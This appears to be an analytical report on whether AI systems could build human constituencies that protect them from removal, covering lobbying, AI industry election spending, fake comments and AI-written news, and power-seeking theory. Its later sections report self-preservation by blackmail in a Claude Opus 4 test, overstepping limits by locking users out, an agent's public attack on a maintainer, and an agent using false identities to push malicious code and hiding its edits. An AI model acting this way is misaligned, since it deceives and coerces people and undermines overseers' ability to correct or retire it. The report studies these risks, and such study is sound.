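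The GOAT token gave its holders no share of any profits. They could gain only if other people paid more for it, which was more likely if the chatbot stayed in the news. Holders therefore had a reason to spread the chatbot's posts, and would have had a reason to object if Ayrey had switched it off. Nobody controlled the price, but Ayrey controlled the wallet that held the chatbot's own tokens and decided which of its posts to publish.

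Token holders may be unreliable defenders. Pensioners have to keep defending their pensions to receive them next year, but token holders can sell. If people expected a regulator to shut the chatbot down, each holder would do best to sell before the others. The few holders with too many tokens to sell quickly might defend the chatbot instead. GOAT later lost more than 90 percent of its peak value. The episode shows that an AI can help create a group with a stake in it, but not that the group would protect it, since Truth Terminal held no office and nobody tried to remove it.

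### Proposals to share AI profits with the public

AI companies and politicians have proposed sharing AI profits more widely. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman suggested taxing land and taxing large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, with the company tax payable in shares. Every adult citizen would get a payment from the resulting fund. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists national funds with stakes in AI among several ideas for governments to consider. Shortly before he became president of South Korea in 2025, Lee Jae-myung suggested that the public could own 30 percent of any Korean company that grew to resemble the chipmaker Nvidia.

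| Benefit | Source of the money | Who controls the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | Mainly payroll taxes | Congress |
| Alaska's dividend | Earnings of a public fund | Legislature, subject to the governor's veto |
| GOAT | Later buyers of the token | Nobody |
| Altman's fund | Taxes on companies and land | Lawmakers who set the tax and the fund's rules |
| OpenAI's proposed fund | Not settled | Government, or a body that it creates |
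| Lee's proposed public stake | Company profits | Government and the company's board |

None of these proposals would let an AI decide who gets paid, so it could not use the payments to reward its supporters. But they would give citizens a stake in the industry. If a law against AI systems in public office reduced AI companies' profits, the fund's payments might fall, and voters would notice. This effect would be strongest under Altman's plan or Lee's, where the public would hold shares in particular companies. A fund that invested widely would lose little from restrictions on one company, and even less from the dismissal of one AI.

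Companies might still favour such funds partly because they would make AI more popular. That is no reason to reject them if people need the money. But a government that created one could invest broadly and give control of the payments to people who do not depend on the AI industry, so that the fund does not add to an AI's protection.

### What sunset clauses and rival providers change

Let *b* be what a person gets each year from an AI, *c* what she expects to get after its removal, and *g* whatever else she would gain by removing it. She has a financial reason to defend it only if

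*b* − *c* > *g*.

Suppose the AI pays someone $1,000 and she would gain $150 from its removal. If the payments would stop, she would be $850 worse off without the AI and should defend it. If a rival would pay her $900 instead, she would lose only $100 in payments, less than the $150 she would gain, and should support removal. But if she thinks there is only an even chance that the rival will keep its promise, she expects $450 from it on average and will still want to keep the AI.

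Credible replacements therefore matter more than generous promises. An existing public fund with payments set by law would make *c* almost equal to *b*. A second company already issuing permits in half the town would do something similar for builders. Rival providers help much less if they all use the same underlying model or if switching means losing years of records.

Benefits are most likely to block withdrawal when recipients depend on them heavily, expect to lose them if the AI is withdrawn, and can influence a body whose agreement is needed. American pensioners come close to this, because they rely on their payments and have an organisation that represents them. Where people lose little, as Uber's passengers did in 2018, or can easily find a substitute, benefits may only delay withdrawal. Delay can still matter, because *c* falls as people come to depend on the AI.

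Under an expiry date, or sunset clause, a policy ends unless its supporters win a vote to keep it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, closed under one. Congress also put one in George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts, but when the date came in 2010, it extended the cuts for two years and then made most of them permanent. Few voters would have noticed the board close, but nearly every taxpayer would have seen a tax increase on the same day if the cuts had expired.

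An expiry date for an AI's powers could fail in the same way if its services would also stop on that date. Keeping the services running would reduce this risk, as would testing another way of issuing permits before the vote.

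## Whether lobbying can capture legislators and regulators

An expiry date on an AI's powers protects people only if those who vote on renewal are free to refuse. Likewise, a regulator's power to order an AI's retirement protects people only if the regulator is free to use it. An AI, or the company that sells it, could try to influence these few officials instead of the public's beliefs or incomes. Industries have tried to influence their regulators for more than a century, and since 2025 the AI industry has also spent heavily on elections.

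### What counts as capture

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something an industry trades for. Governments can forbid and compel, and an industry can use that power to keep out rivals, hold back substitutes or fix prices. In return, it gives politicians "votes and resources", such as campaign contributions and jobs for party workers. Most voters don't object because, as Olson argued, each has too little at stake.

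Stigler tested the idea on state limits on truck weights. In the early 1930s, railways wanted these limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, while farmers owned nearly a million trucks and wanted to use heavy ones. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farms had more of them, where longer rail journeys meant trucks competed less, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of freight if it served two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds if it served only one, a difference that road safety seems unlikely to explain.

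An industry may be able to capture officials without paying them. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. In information capture, companies shape what officials know. In cultural capture, officials share the industry's outlook, perhaps because they have friends there or admire its founders. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI policy is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast and the companies know far more about it than officials do. Officials who recognise their ignorance ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies.

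This makes capture easy to suspect, and Carpenter and Moss (2014) think in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that people diagnose it too readily. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation has shifted repeatedly from the public interest towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A company meeting a regulator and later getting a favourable rule is not enough.

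One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal commission that regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss compare it to evidence in a murder inquiry that the victim had quarrelled with his son a few days earlier, which would make the son a suspect but wouldn't be enough to convict him.

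They also point out that a policy can survive because of inertia, because the constitution makes change difficult, or because people like it. So an AI could keep its office for ten years without having captured any legislators or regulators.

The public interest is the hardest part of the test to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that capture comes in degrees, and that researchers could infer the public interest from the laws Congress has passed. This method works when a regulator ignores its own statute but not when the industry helped write the statute, so capture of a legislature is harder to establish than capture of a regulator.

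### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss, as an important channel of influence. Experts named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and the way companies release or withhold information in nine. They named donations and gifts in only four.

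A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because debating those details with them is like debating military strategy with the military, which has all the statistics and can produce more. Wei and colleagues also cite counts showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023 and that industry had hired 85 percent of them.

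Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed Stigler's classic case, in which established companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reached a more alarming conclusion. It identified 27 patterns of capture and found 249 examples in 100 news articles about the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The examples show that companies try hard to influence policy, but most are much weaker evidence that regulation changed, because a company can repeat such a claim for years without changing a rule.

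Like AI companies, groups that stand to lose from AI might capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, health-care providers and media companies, all of whom could lobby for rules that protect them from it. In a town with a planning AI, architects and surveyors might be the better-organised side.

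### Election spending and the Bores race

The interviews took place before the industry's largest political campaign. In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants one light set of federal rules in place of differing state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put its funds at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that the network's main committee had raised.

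Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that would make large AI companies publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, a television advertisement claimed the bill would cost jobs and leave "dysfunctional bureaucrats" in charge of AI.

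Bores lost the primary in June 2026. But NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent $15 million to help him, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. His loss is poor evidence that the better-funded side wins.

The attack may have worked in another way, by deterring other legislators, who saw that someone who wrote an AI law had to face an $8 million campaign. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the aim was to intimidate legislators, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If she is right, the main effect would be that legislators don't introduce bills, which election results can't show.

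### The November 2026 midterms

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

NDTV Profit gave these figures just after the election. Leading the Future has the better win rate partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so her defeat doesn't show that AI money hurt her.

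Both networks had already pulled back by then. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) relays an Intercept analysis that found the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

The money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and came out in favour of the state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. In Stigler's account, politicians deliver regulation in return for support, but a politician who already has that support can change his mind.

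After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he cancelled a planned gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

Leading the Future could still achieve a lot by blocking laws. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators are enough to stop it. But the group also wants to override state rules, and Congress would have to pass a law to do that, which faces the same obstacle. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Veto points would therefore help an AI that already had standing in federal law much more than they help an industry that wants to remove state laws.

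### What voters want and what states have passed

The public mostly favours regulation. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In NBC's midterm exit poll, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

It is less clear how many people base their vote on the issue. Exit polling found that 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, whereas HR NEWS reports that AI ranked low in polls about what decides people's votes. People probably give AI more weight when asked about it directly. Data centres also affect neighbours and electricity bills, unlike a rule about safety protocols, and 43 cities voted to restrict them.

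States have passed AI safety laws despite the lobbying. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to the California law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act, although OpenAI's president was by then funding the campaign against Bores.

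Industry support doesn't mean that these laws are a product of capture. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law, because complying costs them little and competitors have to match them. That may be part of why Anthropic, which already published a safety framework, supported SB 53. But the public also gains if a company can no longer drop a safety practice when it becomes inconvenient.

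Another design hands some of the regulator's work to private bodies. The version of SB 813 that California legislators debated in 2025 proposed that approved private organisations certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection from lawsuits. This could bring in expertise the state lacks. It could also create a new route to capture if developers choose their certifier, because a certifier that often refused to approve models would lose customers.

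### Manufactured public support

Lobbyists are more persuasive when the public seems to agree with them, and software can fake that agreement. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, and a college student had used software to submit 7.7 million against it.

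Those comments were often repetitive, which made them easier to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, and submitted them to the responsible federal agency. They made up more than half of the comments it received. When he asked people to tell his comments from real ones, they did no better than chance. He then told the agency what he had done, and it removed them.

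In 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that Southern California's air-quality agency had received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas heaters, sent through a company that advertised its use of AI. When staff contacted some of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5. Businesses had also opposed it, so the comments may not have decided the vote.

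US agencies are supposed to weigh the content of comments and don't have to follow the majority. This limits the value of sending a million copies of one complaint, but not of sending 10,000 different technical objections. If each objection took an official ten minutes to read, all of them would take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. Wei and colleagues call this information overload, and only one of their experts thought it mattered in AI policy in 2024.

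Someone can also manufacture news. The AI-generated site that Barnett mentions is Acutus. Johnston (2026) investigated it in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* after a "Michael Chen" emailed an AI policy campaigner for comment, and could find no reporter by that name. An AI detector flagged 69 percent of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-written and another 28 percent as partly so. The site's code included a button to generate a draft and fields for instructions to an "AI interviewer". The site's records showed that reviewing a typical article took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last.

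About 15 percent of the articles were about AI, and they tended to attack Anthropic, state regulation and the industry's critics. The link Johnston draws between Acutus and the super PAC Leading the Future is indirect. A public relations man who promoted Acutus runs a firm whose clients include a consultancy, and that consultancy's chief executive co-founded the super PAC. Landymore calls the evidence circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. Leading the Future said it did not use the site and had not known about it, according to Obsolete. Few people seem to have read Acutus.

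WIRED reported that Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, also paid social media influencers who did not disclose the payment to their followers, according to Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

### Authenticating comments and disclosing who paid

Agencies could make false support much harder to produce:

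- An agency can email each commenter a link to confirm the comment. This stops people from using a stranger's address, but not from creating thousands of new ones.
- It can let people log in with the identity they use for taxes or benefits, and accept one comment per person on each proposal. It could check a name without publishing it.
- It can contact a random sample of commenters and ask whether they wrote. If 3,000 of 10,000 comments were fake, a sample of 20 would almost certainly include some.
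- It can require whoever organises a campaign to say who paid for it and whether AI wrote the comments.

Identity checks would shut out some people, including those without documents and employees who want to report wrongdoing. An agency could still read unverified comments for evidence but ignore them when judging how much support a proposal has.

Disclosure rules for elections also have gaps. Leading the Future must name its donors, but HR NEWS notes that Build American AI can run advertisements about political issues without disclosing who funds it. Legislators could close that gap and require labels on news articles written by software.

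None of this would stop a company from using AI to persuade real people, who would then send comments under their own names and pass every identity check. Judging by the petition experiments, this method seems more effective.

### Whether companies are the real actors

In all these cases, people appear to have chosen the goal, and AI was a tool where it played a part. Investors and executives funded the super PACs, and broadband companies paid for the comments in 2017. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about what AI is and whether it is safe often draw attention away from the companies and financiers who are gaining control of money, chips, data centres and labour. In their view, even calls for regulation can serve those companies, as when Sam Altman asked Congress in 2023 for an agency to license AI developers. Their argument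 implies that concern about an AI that cultivates supporters is also a distraction.

This view has several strengths. It doesn't require assuming that the AI wants anything, because a company gains whenever its AI keeps a contract or an office. It also points to remedies that governments already have, such as competition law and capital gains taxes. And a company that captured a regulator might prefer people to blame the AI, an excuse this view makes harder to use.

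But Vertesi and colleagues think that critics can strengthen the industry even while opposing it, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against their view. AI companies also disagree with one another, as the two networks' spending on Bores shows. That rivalry offers limited protection because both networks promote AI, though they disagree about how to regulate it. Neither would have an obvious reason to campaign for removing an AI from office. That campaign would have to come from voters, people who had lost work to the AI, or groups outside the industry.

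The reading also describes who makes the decisions now. Companies already delegate much of their other work to AI and could delegate these decisions too.

### If an AI directed the spending

Suppose a company gives its AI a budget and tells it to get the town's planning contract renewed. On its own initiative, the AI identifies the three undecided council members, funds a charity that one of them runs, and pays for advertisements against another.

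Public disclosures would name the company whose money was spent, and voters would not learn that an AI had picked the targets. Capture would also be harder to prove under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires the industry to have intended it. But investigators might have better evidence than usual, because they could read the AI's instructions and the record of what it did. A law could make the company responsible for its AI's political spending regardless of what the company intended.

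An AI would also lack some of the restraints on human donors. Brockman cancelled his gift after his company's employees protested, and Conway was willing to break with the group in public. An AI running a fund would have no colleagues to pressure it in these ways. It could also track what thousands of politicians said and pay them in small instalments, which might prevent another case like Donalds.

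### If an AI advised officials or did the regulator's analysis

Officials know whom a lobbyist works for, but an official who asks an AI to summarise 10,000 comments may not consider that its maker could have an interest in the answer. If the model gave slightly more space to comments in favour of AI, the official would get a skewed picture without meeting anyone. Many agencies might use the same model, so they would all lean the same way, much as regulators do in cultural capture. The model could also pass on other people's propaganda. Johnston found signs that the makers of Acutus wanted AI models to read the site, including a file that described it to them as independent journalism.

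The risk is greatest when the regulator relies on an AI for analysis. Suppose a regulator will suspend a planning AI that makes more than 100 serious errors a year. The AI makes 120, but the regulator counts them with a model from the same company that misses one in five. The regulator therefore counts only 96 and doesn't suspend the AI. Regulation has shifted in the company's favour although nobody lobbied, donated or threatened. If nobody intended the shift, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, but the effect on the town would be the same.

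The regulator can guard against this by using a model from an unconnected supplier and having staff recheck some decisions by hand. If the first model had misjudged 10 percent of decisions, a random sample of 50 would have about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9^50) of missing every error. If it had misjudged 1 percent, that chance would be about 61 percent (0.99^50), and staff would need to check about 300 decisions to reduce it to 5 percent. They would also have to be able to judge a planning application without the AI's help.

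## Whether AI systems would seek human supporters on their own

In most of the cases so far, someone other than the AI chose the goal. For example, a company told the town's planning AI to get its contract renewed, and investors paid for software that promoted their views. An AI might also look for supporters without anyone asking it to. It would need a reason to want them and a way to win them over or reward them.

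### Why most goals might give an AI a reason to seek power

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that some things would help an AI achieve almost any final goal. Their examples included money, information, greater intelligence and survival, since an AI that has been switched off can't do anything. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would therefore pursue the same few things. Later writers grouped these things together as power. If an AI's standing depends on recognition, human defenders would also seem to help it achieve almost any goal.

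Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of this argument he can prove. He imagines an agent facing a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each plan it could follow gives every outcome some probability, and he calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. If L(*t*) is the set of all lotteries the agent can choose from in position *t*, then position 1 gives it more power than position 2 if

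L(*t*₂) ⊂ L(*t*₁).

In other words, the agent could bring about everything from position 1 that it could from position 2, and something more.

Tarsney then assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's goals, so he treats them as drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He also assumes that the agent cares which outcome it gets. He proves that such an agent is more likely to choose position 1 than position 2. If position 1 extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an AI that keeps running could usually do nothing and get the same results as if it had been switched off.

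But most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. In a version of his example with ten outcomes, the agent can either rule out one outcome and make the other nine equally likely, or give one outcome a 3 in 12 chance and the other nine a 1 in 12 chance each.

| What the agent wants | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
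|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome (0); the other nine are fine (1 each) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| To get one good outcome (1); the other nine are worthless (0 each) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An AI that wins human supporters usually has to keep serving their interests, which can conflict with its other goals. A town-planning AI supported by 50 builders is harder to remove, but it has to keep issuing their permits quickly. That might suit an AI that mainly wanted to avoid retirement. If it wanted to turn half the town into a park, the builders would be an obstacle. Tarsney's theorems can't be used to predict which it would choose without more information about its goals.

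Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. He expects it to predict relatively little about agents in a world like today's, where power is limited and pursuing it is risky. An AI that depends on council votes is one such agent. Suppose it values its present position at 0.6, complete control at 1 and retirement at 0. It should try for complete control if the chance of failing and being retired is below 40 percent. If success would bring only a friendly council, worth 0.7, it should try only if that chance is below about 14 percent, since 0.7 × (1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.6, the value of its present position.

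### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people often run three claims together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Someone might accept that money would help them achieve many of their goals but not rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI could likewise find power useful and still not seek it.

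Thorstad also criticises a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They took the values an agent gives to different outcomes and shuffled them among those outcomes. In many situations, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open as closing them. Shutdown closes nearly all options, so an agent with most of these versions would avoid it.

Thorstad replies that shuffled values are a poor guide to how an actual agent will behave. Suppose he gives helping an old woman across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't luck that he doesn't have those values. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, more of the possible shuffles would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to commit a crime. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random either, though he accepts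 that training can instil some goals they didn't intend. One agent that learned to open chests with keys, for example, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

To support the claim that newer systems understand instructions better, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and the answer was no. That is reassuring about its grasp of morality, but a model can give the right answer in conversation and still behave badly while carrying out a task.

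Thorstad's objection is strongest against the third claim, but an AI wouldn't have to go nearly that far to cultivate supporters. Many people who would never rob a bank ask colleagues to support them for a promotion. An AI with ordinary human scruples might likewise see nothing wrong with asking residents to speak up for it. Thorstad is still right that the usefulness of having supporters doesn't by itself show that an AI would seek them.

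### Whether human support is a special case

An AI that wanted to protect itself might have quicker methods than winning human supporters, such as copying itself to another computer. Building that support could take years, and companies sometimes replace a model within months. The AI would have to remember its supporters from one conversation to the next and care about benefits that might go mainly to a later model.

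Each person an AI approached could also report it. If each had a 1 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, an approach to 50 people would have about a 60 percent chance of staying secret (0.99^50). With 500 people, the chance would be below 1 percent. A developer that found out could retrain or retire the model, so an AI that sought supporters to avoid retirement might be retired sooner.

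These risks are much smaller if the AI asks openly. Residents may not object to a planning assistant that ends its messages by asking them to tell the council if it has been helpful, since companies often do the same. An AI could also gain supporters without planning to, if training it on users' approval makes people attached to it. So the theory gives little reason to expect a long secret campaign, but it doesn't rule out modest, open requests for support.

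### Pleas to decision-makers

Nobody has yet reported an AI building a political constituency for itself on its own initiative, but some systems have tried to influence particular people who stood in their way.

In a test that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company. Fortune (2025) reported that the model read in emails that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers had told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* reported that the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement did not.

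The testers had deliberately limited the model to blackmail or accepting replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. These pleas are the behaviour closest to cultivation, and they fit the idea that an AI's ethics might rule out crime but allow campaigning. They are still only a small step towards cultivation, because the model was asking people who already had the power to decide. The test doesn't show whether it would have tried to organise customers or staff.

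In another kind of test, Claude Opus 4 did contact outsiders. Anthropic's safety report, as quoted by Simon Willison, says the model would sometimes lock users out of systems or send bulk emails about them when they were doing something seriously wrong and the testers had given it command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative". It was trying to expose the users rather than protect itself.

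Anthropic also found no significant signs of coherent hidden goals in the model, according to a passage quoted by John Gruber (2025). The tests therefore show what the model would do when a scenario gave it a reason to resist replacement, but not that it looked for ways to stay in use at other times.

### A public attack on a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change because the project requires a human to take part in and understand each new contribution. According to his account, reprinted in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent then researched him and published a blog post that called the decision prejudice and blamed it on his insecurity. In the post,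 the agent asked readers whether they would let "gatekeepers" like him decide who could contribute.

Unlike Claude's pleas, this was an appeal to the public against the person with the power to decide. It had some effect. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post instead of his. He didn't count them, though, and siding with an agent in a comment takes very little effort. The project didn't accept the code, and the agent later apologised.

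The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, blog often, and answer comments without asking first, but denied ordering or reading the attack. The agent's personality file described it as a programming god and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Nobody has published the complete logs, which might settle the question, and Gizmodo criticized some of the coverage as too credulous.

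Even if the operator's account is true, the instructions explain much of the agent's behavior. They told it to blog about its work, hold strong opinions and stand its ground, so it didn't need a general desire for power to attack someone who rejected its code. It was also trying to get the code accepted, and it did not ask readers to protect it from being switched off.

### False supporters in a security test

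The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a more deceptive attempt to influence a maintainer. The institute had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, it counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

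The agent's instructions neither told it to deceive anyone nor prohibited it from doing so. The testers had given it open internet access and turned off filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent think it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. The mistake only partly explains the behaviour, since agents sometimes behaved this way with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how likely this behaviour is elsewhere.

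The agent was trying to finish a task and its supporters didn't exist, so the case is closer to the fake comments sent to American regulators than to a constituency. An AI that can invent ten supporters in a few minutes may have little reason to spend years winning real ones. But invented supporters can't vote, strike or refuse to carry out an order, and this attempt failed because one person checked the code.

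### Personas that lead users to spread them

Adele Lopez described a less deliberate form of recruitment in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a LessWrong post. She found that from about spring 2025, some people's chatbots, most often GPT-4o, took on similar mystical personas. Their users started websites and online groups for these personas, and posted prompts that other people could paste into a chatbot to bring out a similar one. Some of these users also campaigned for AI rights.

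Lopez's evidence shows that people did this work and that the personas' messages encouraged it. Much of the evidence comes from what users chose to post, so it doesn't show how common the personas were or how each conversation began. Many of the users were already interested in mysticism or AI consciousness, and chatbots tend to adopt the themes and tone of the people they talk to, so a user could have prompted a persona without meaning to.

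Such personas could spread even if no chatbot had the goal of spreading them. Suppose one user in ten posts a prompt, and each prompt leads 12 other people to start the persona. Then 1,000 users produce 1,200 new ones, and the persona spreads. If each prompt attracts only eight people, 1,000 users produce 800, and the persona gradually dies out. Personas that happen to encourage posting will therefore become more common than others, just as chain letters last longer when they include a request for copies.

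This is a form of cultivation, but the users may be loyal to a persona rather than to a particular system, and they can try to recreate that persona in another company's chatbot.

### Whether an AI can own money or run a company

An AI that wanted to pay its supporters would need money. No American state treats AI as a legal person, so an AI can't own money there, but it can control cryptocurrency. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and software can store and use a key. The law would probably treat the money as belonging to whoever set up the AI. Truth Terminal's creator kept control of its wallet.

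Contracts work similarly. Under a uniform law that most American states have adopted, software can make a contract even if no person reviews the terms. But the contract binds the people or companies using the software, not the software.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that company law may offer a way around these limits:

1. A person sets up a limited liability company and becomes its only member, or owner.
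2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain AI decides.
3. She gives the company some money.
4. She resigns as a member and leaves the company without any human owner.

Although the AI still isn't a legal person, the company is one, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue. The company's own rules require it to follow the AI's decisions.

The last step is the most doubtful, because many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that some of these laws let the operating agreement override that rule, and that two companies could also avoid dissolution by owning each other. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, agreed that companies run by algorithms were possible and worried that states competing for business would be slow to stop them. The lawyer Matthew Scherer thought Bayern had misread the statutes.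 No court appears to have settled the question.

*AI, Strategic Misalignment, and Paths to Legal Autonomy*, an online essay, cites laws in Wyoming, Tennessee, Vermont and Utah under which organisations run partly by blockchain software can register as companies. These organisations usually have human members, so the laws alone don't give an AI control of a company. The author also asked three chatbots how they would seek legal recognition. They judged one another's plans too ambitious, but drafted a court petition at the author's request. This shows that chatbots can do some of the paperwork when asked, but not that they want legal rights. A person would still have to file the petition.

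A company run by an AI could in principle fund politics too, since American companies may pay for independent election advertisements and give to super PACs. But it would still need people's help. A bank normally asks which human controls a company before opening an account, and a political committee needs a treasurer. It is also against federal law for someone to let a company make political donations in her name.

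### How much bans on AI personhood protect people

Idaho passed a law against granting AI personhood in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. These laws prevent an AI from owning property directly. They don't clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, in which the legal person is a company that software helps to run. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager.

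Such bars make patronage harder. If an AI can't hold money itself, each payment depends on a person or company that could refuse to make it, keep the money or tell the authorities, and that a court could fine. But the bars don't stop an AI from gaining support through persuasion, emotional attachment or benefits it provides as part of its job. For example, a planning AI could favour certain builders without owning anything, because the council has already given it the power to issue permits.

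Federal election law defines a contribution as something given by a "person", a term that covers companies and other groups but doesn't mention AI, so someone might argue that money from an AI isn't a contribution. Courts would probably treat the money as coming from the AI's owner, but legislators could remove the doubt by writing that into the law. A ban that lets an AI spend money only through people also gives it more reason to find people who will help it.

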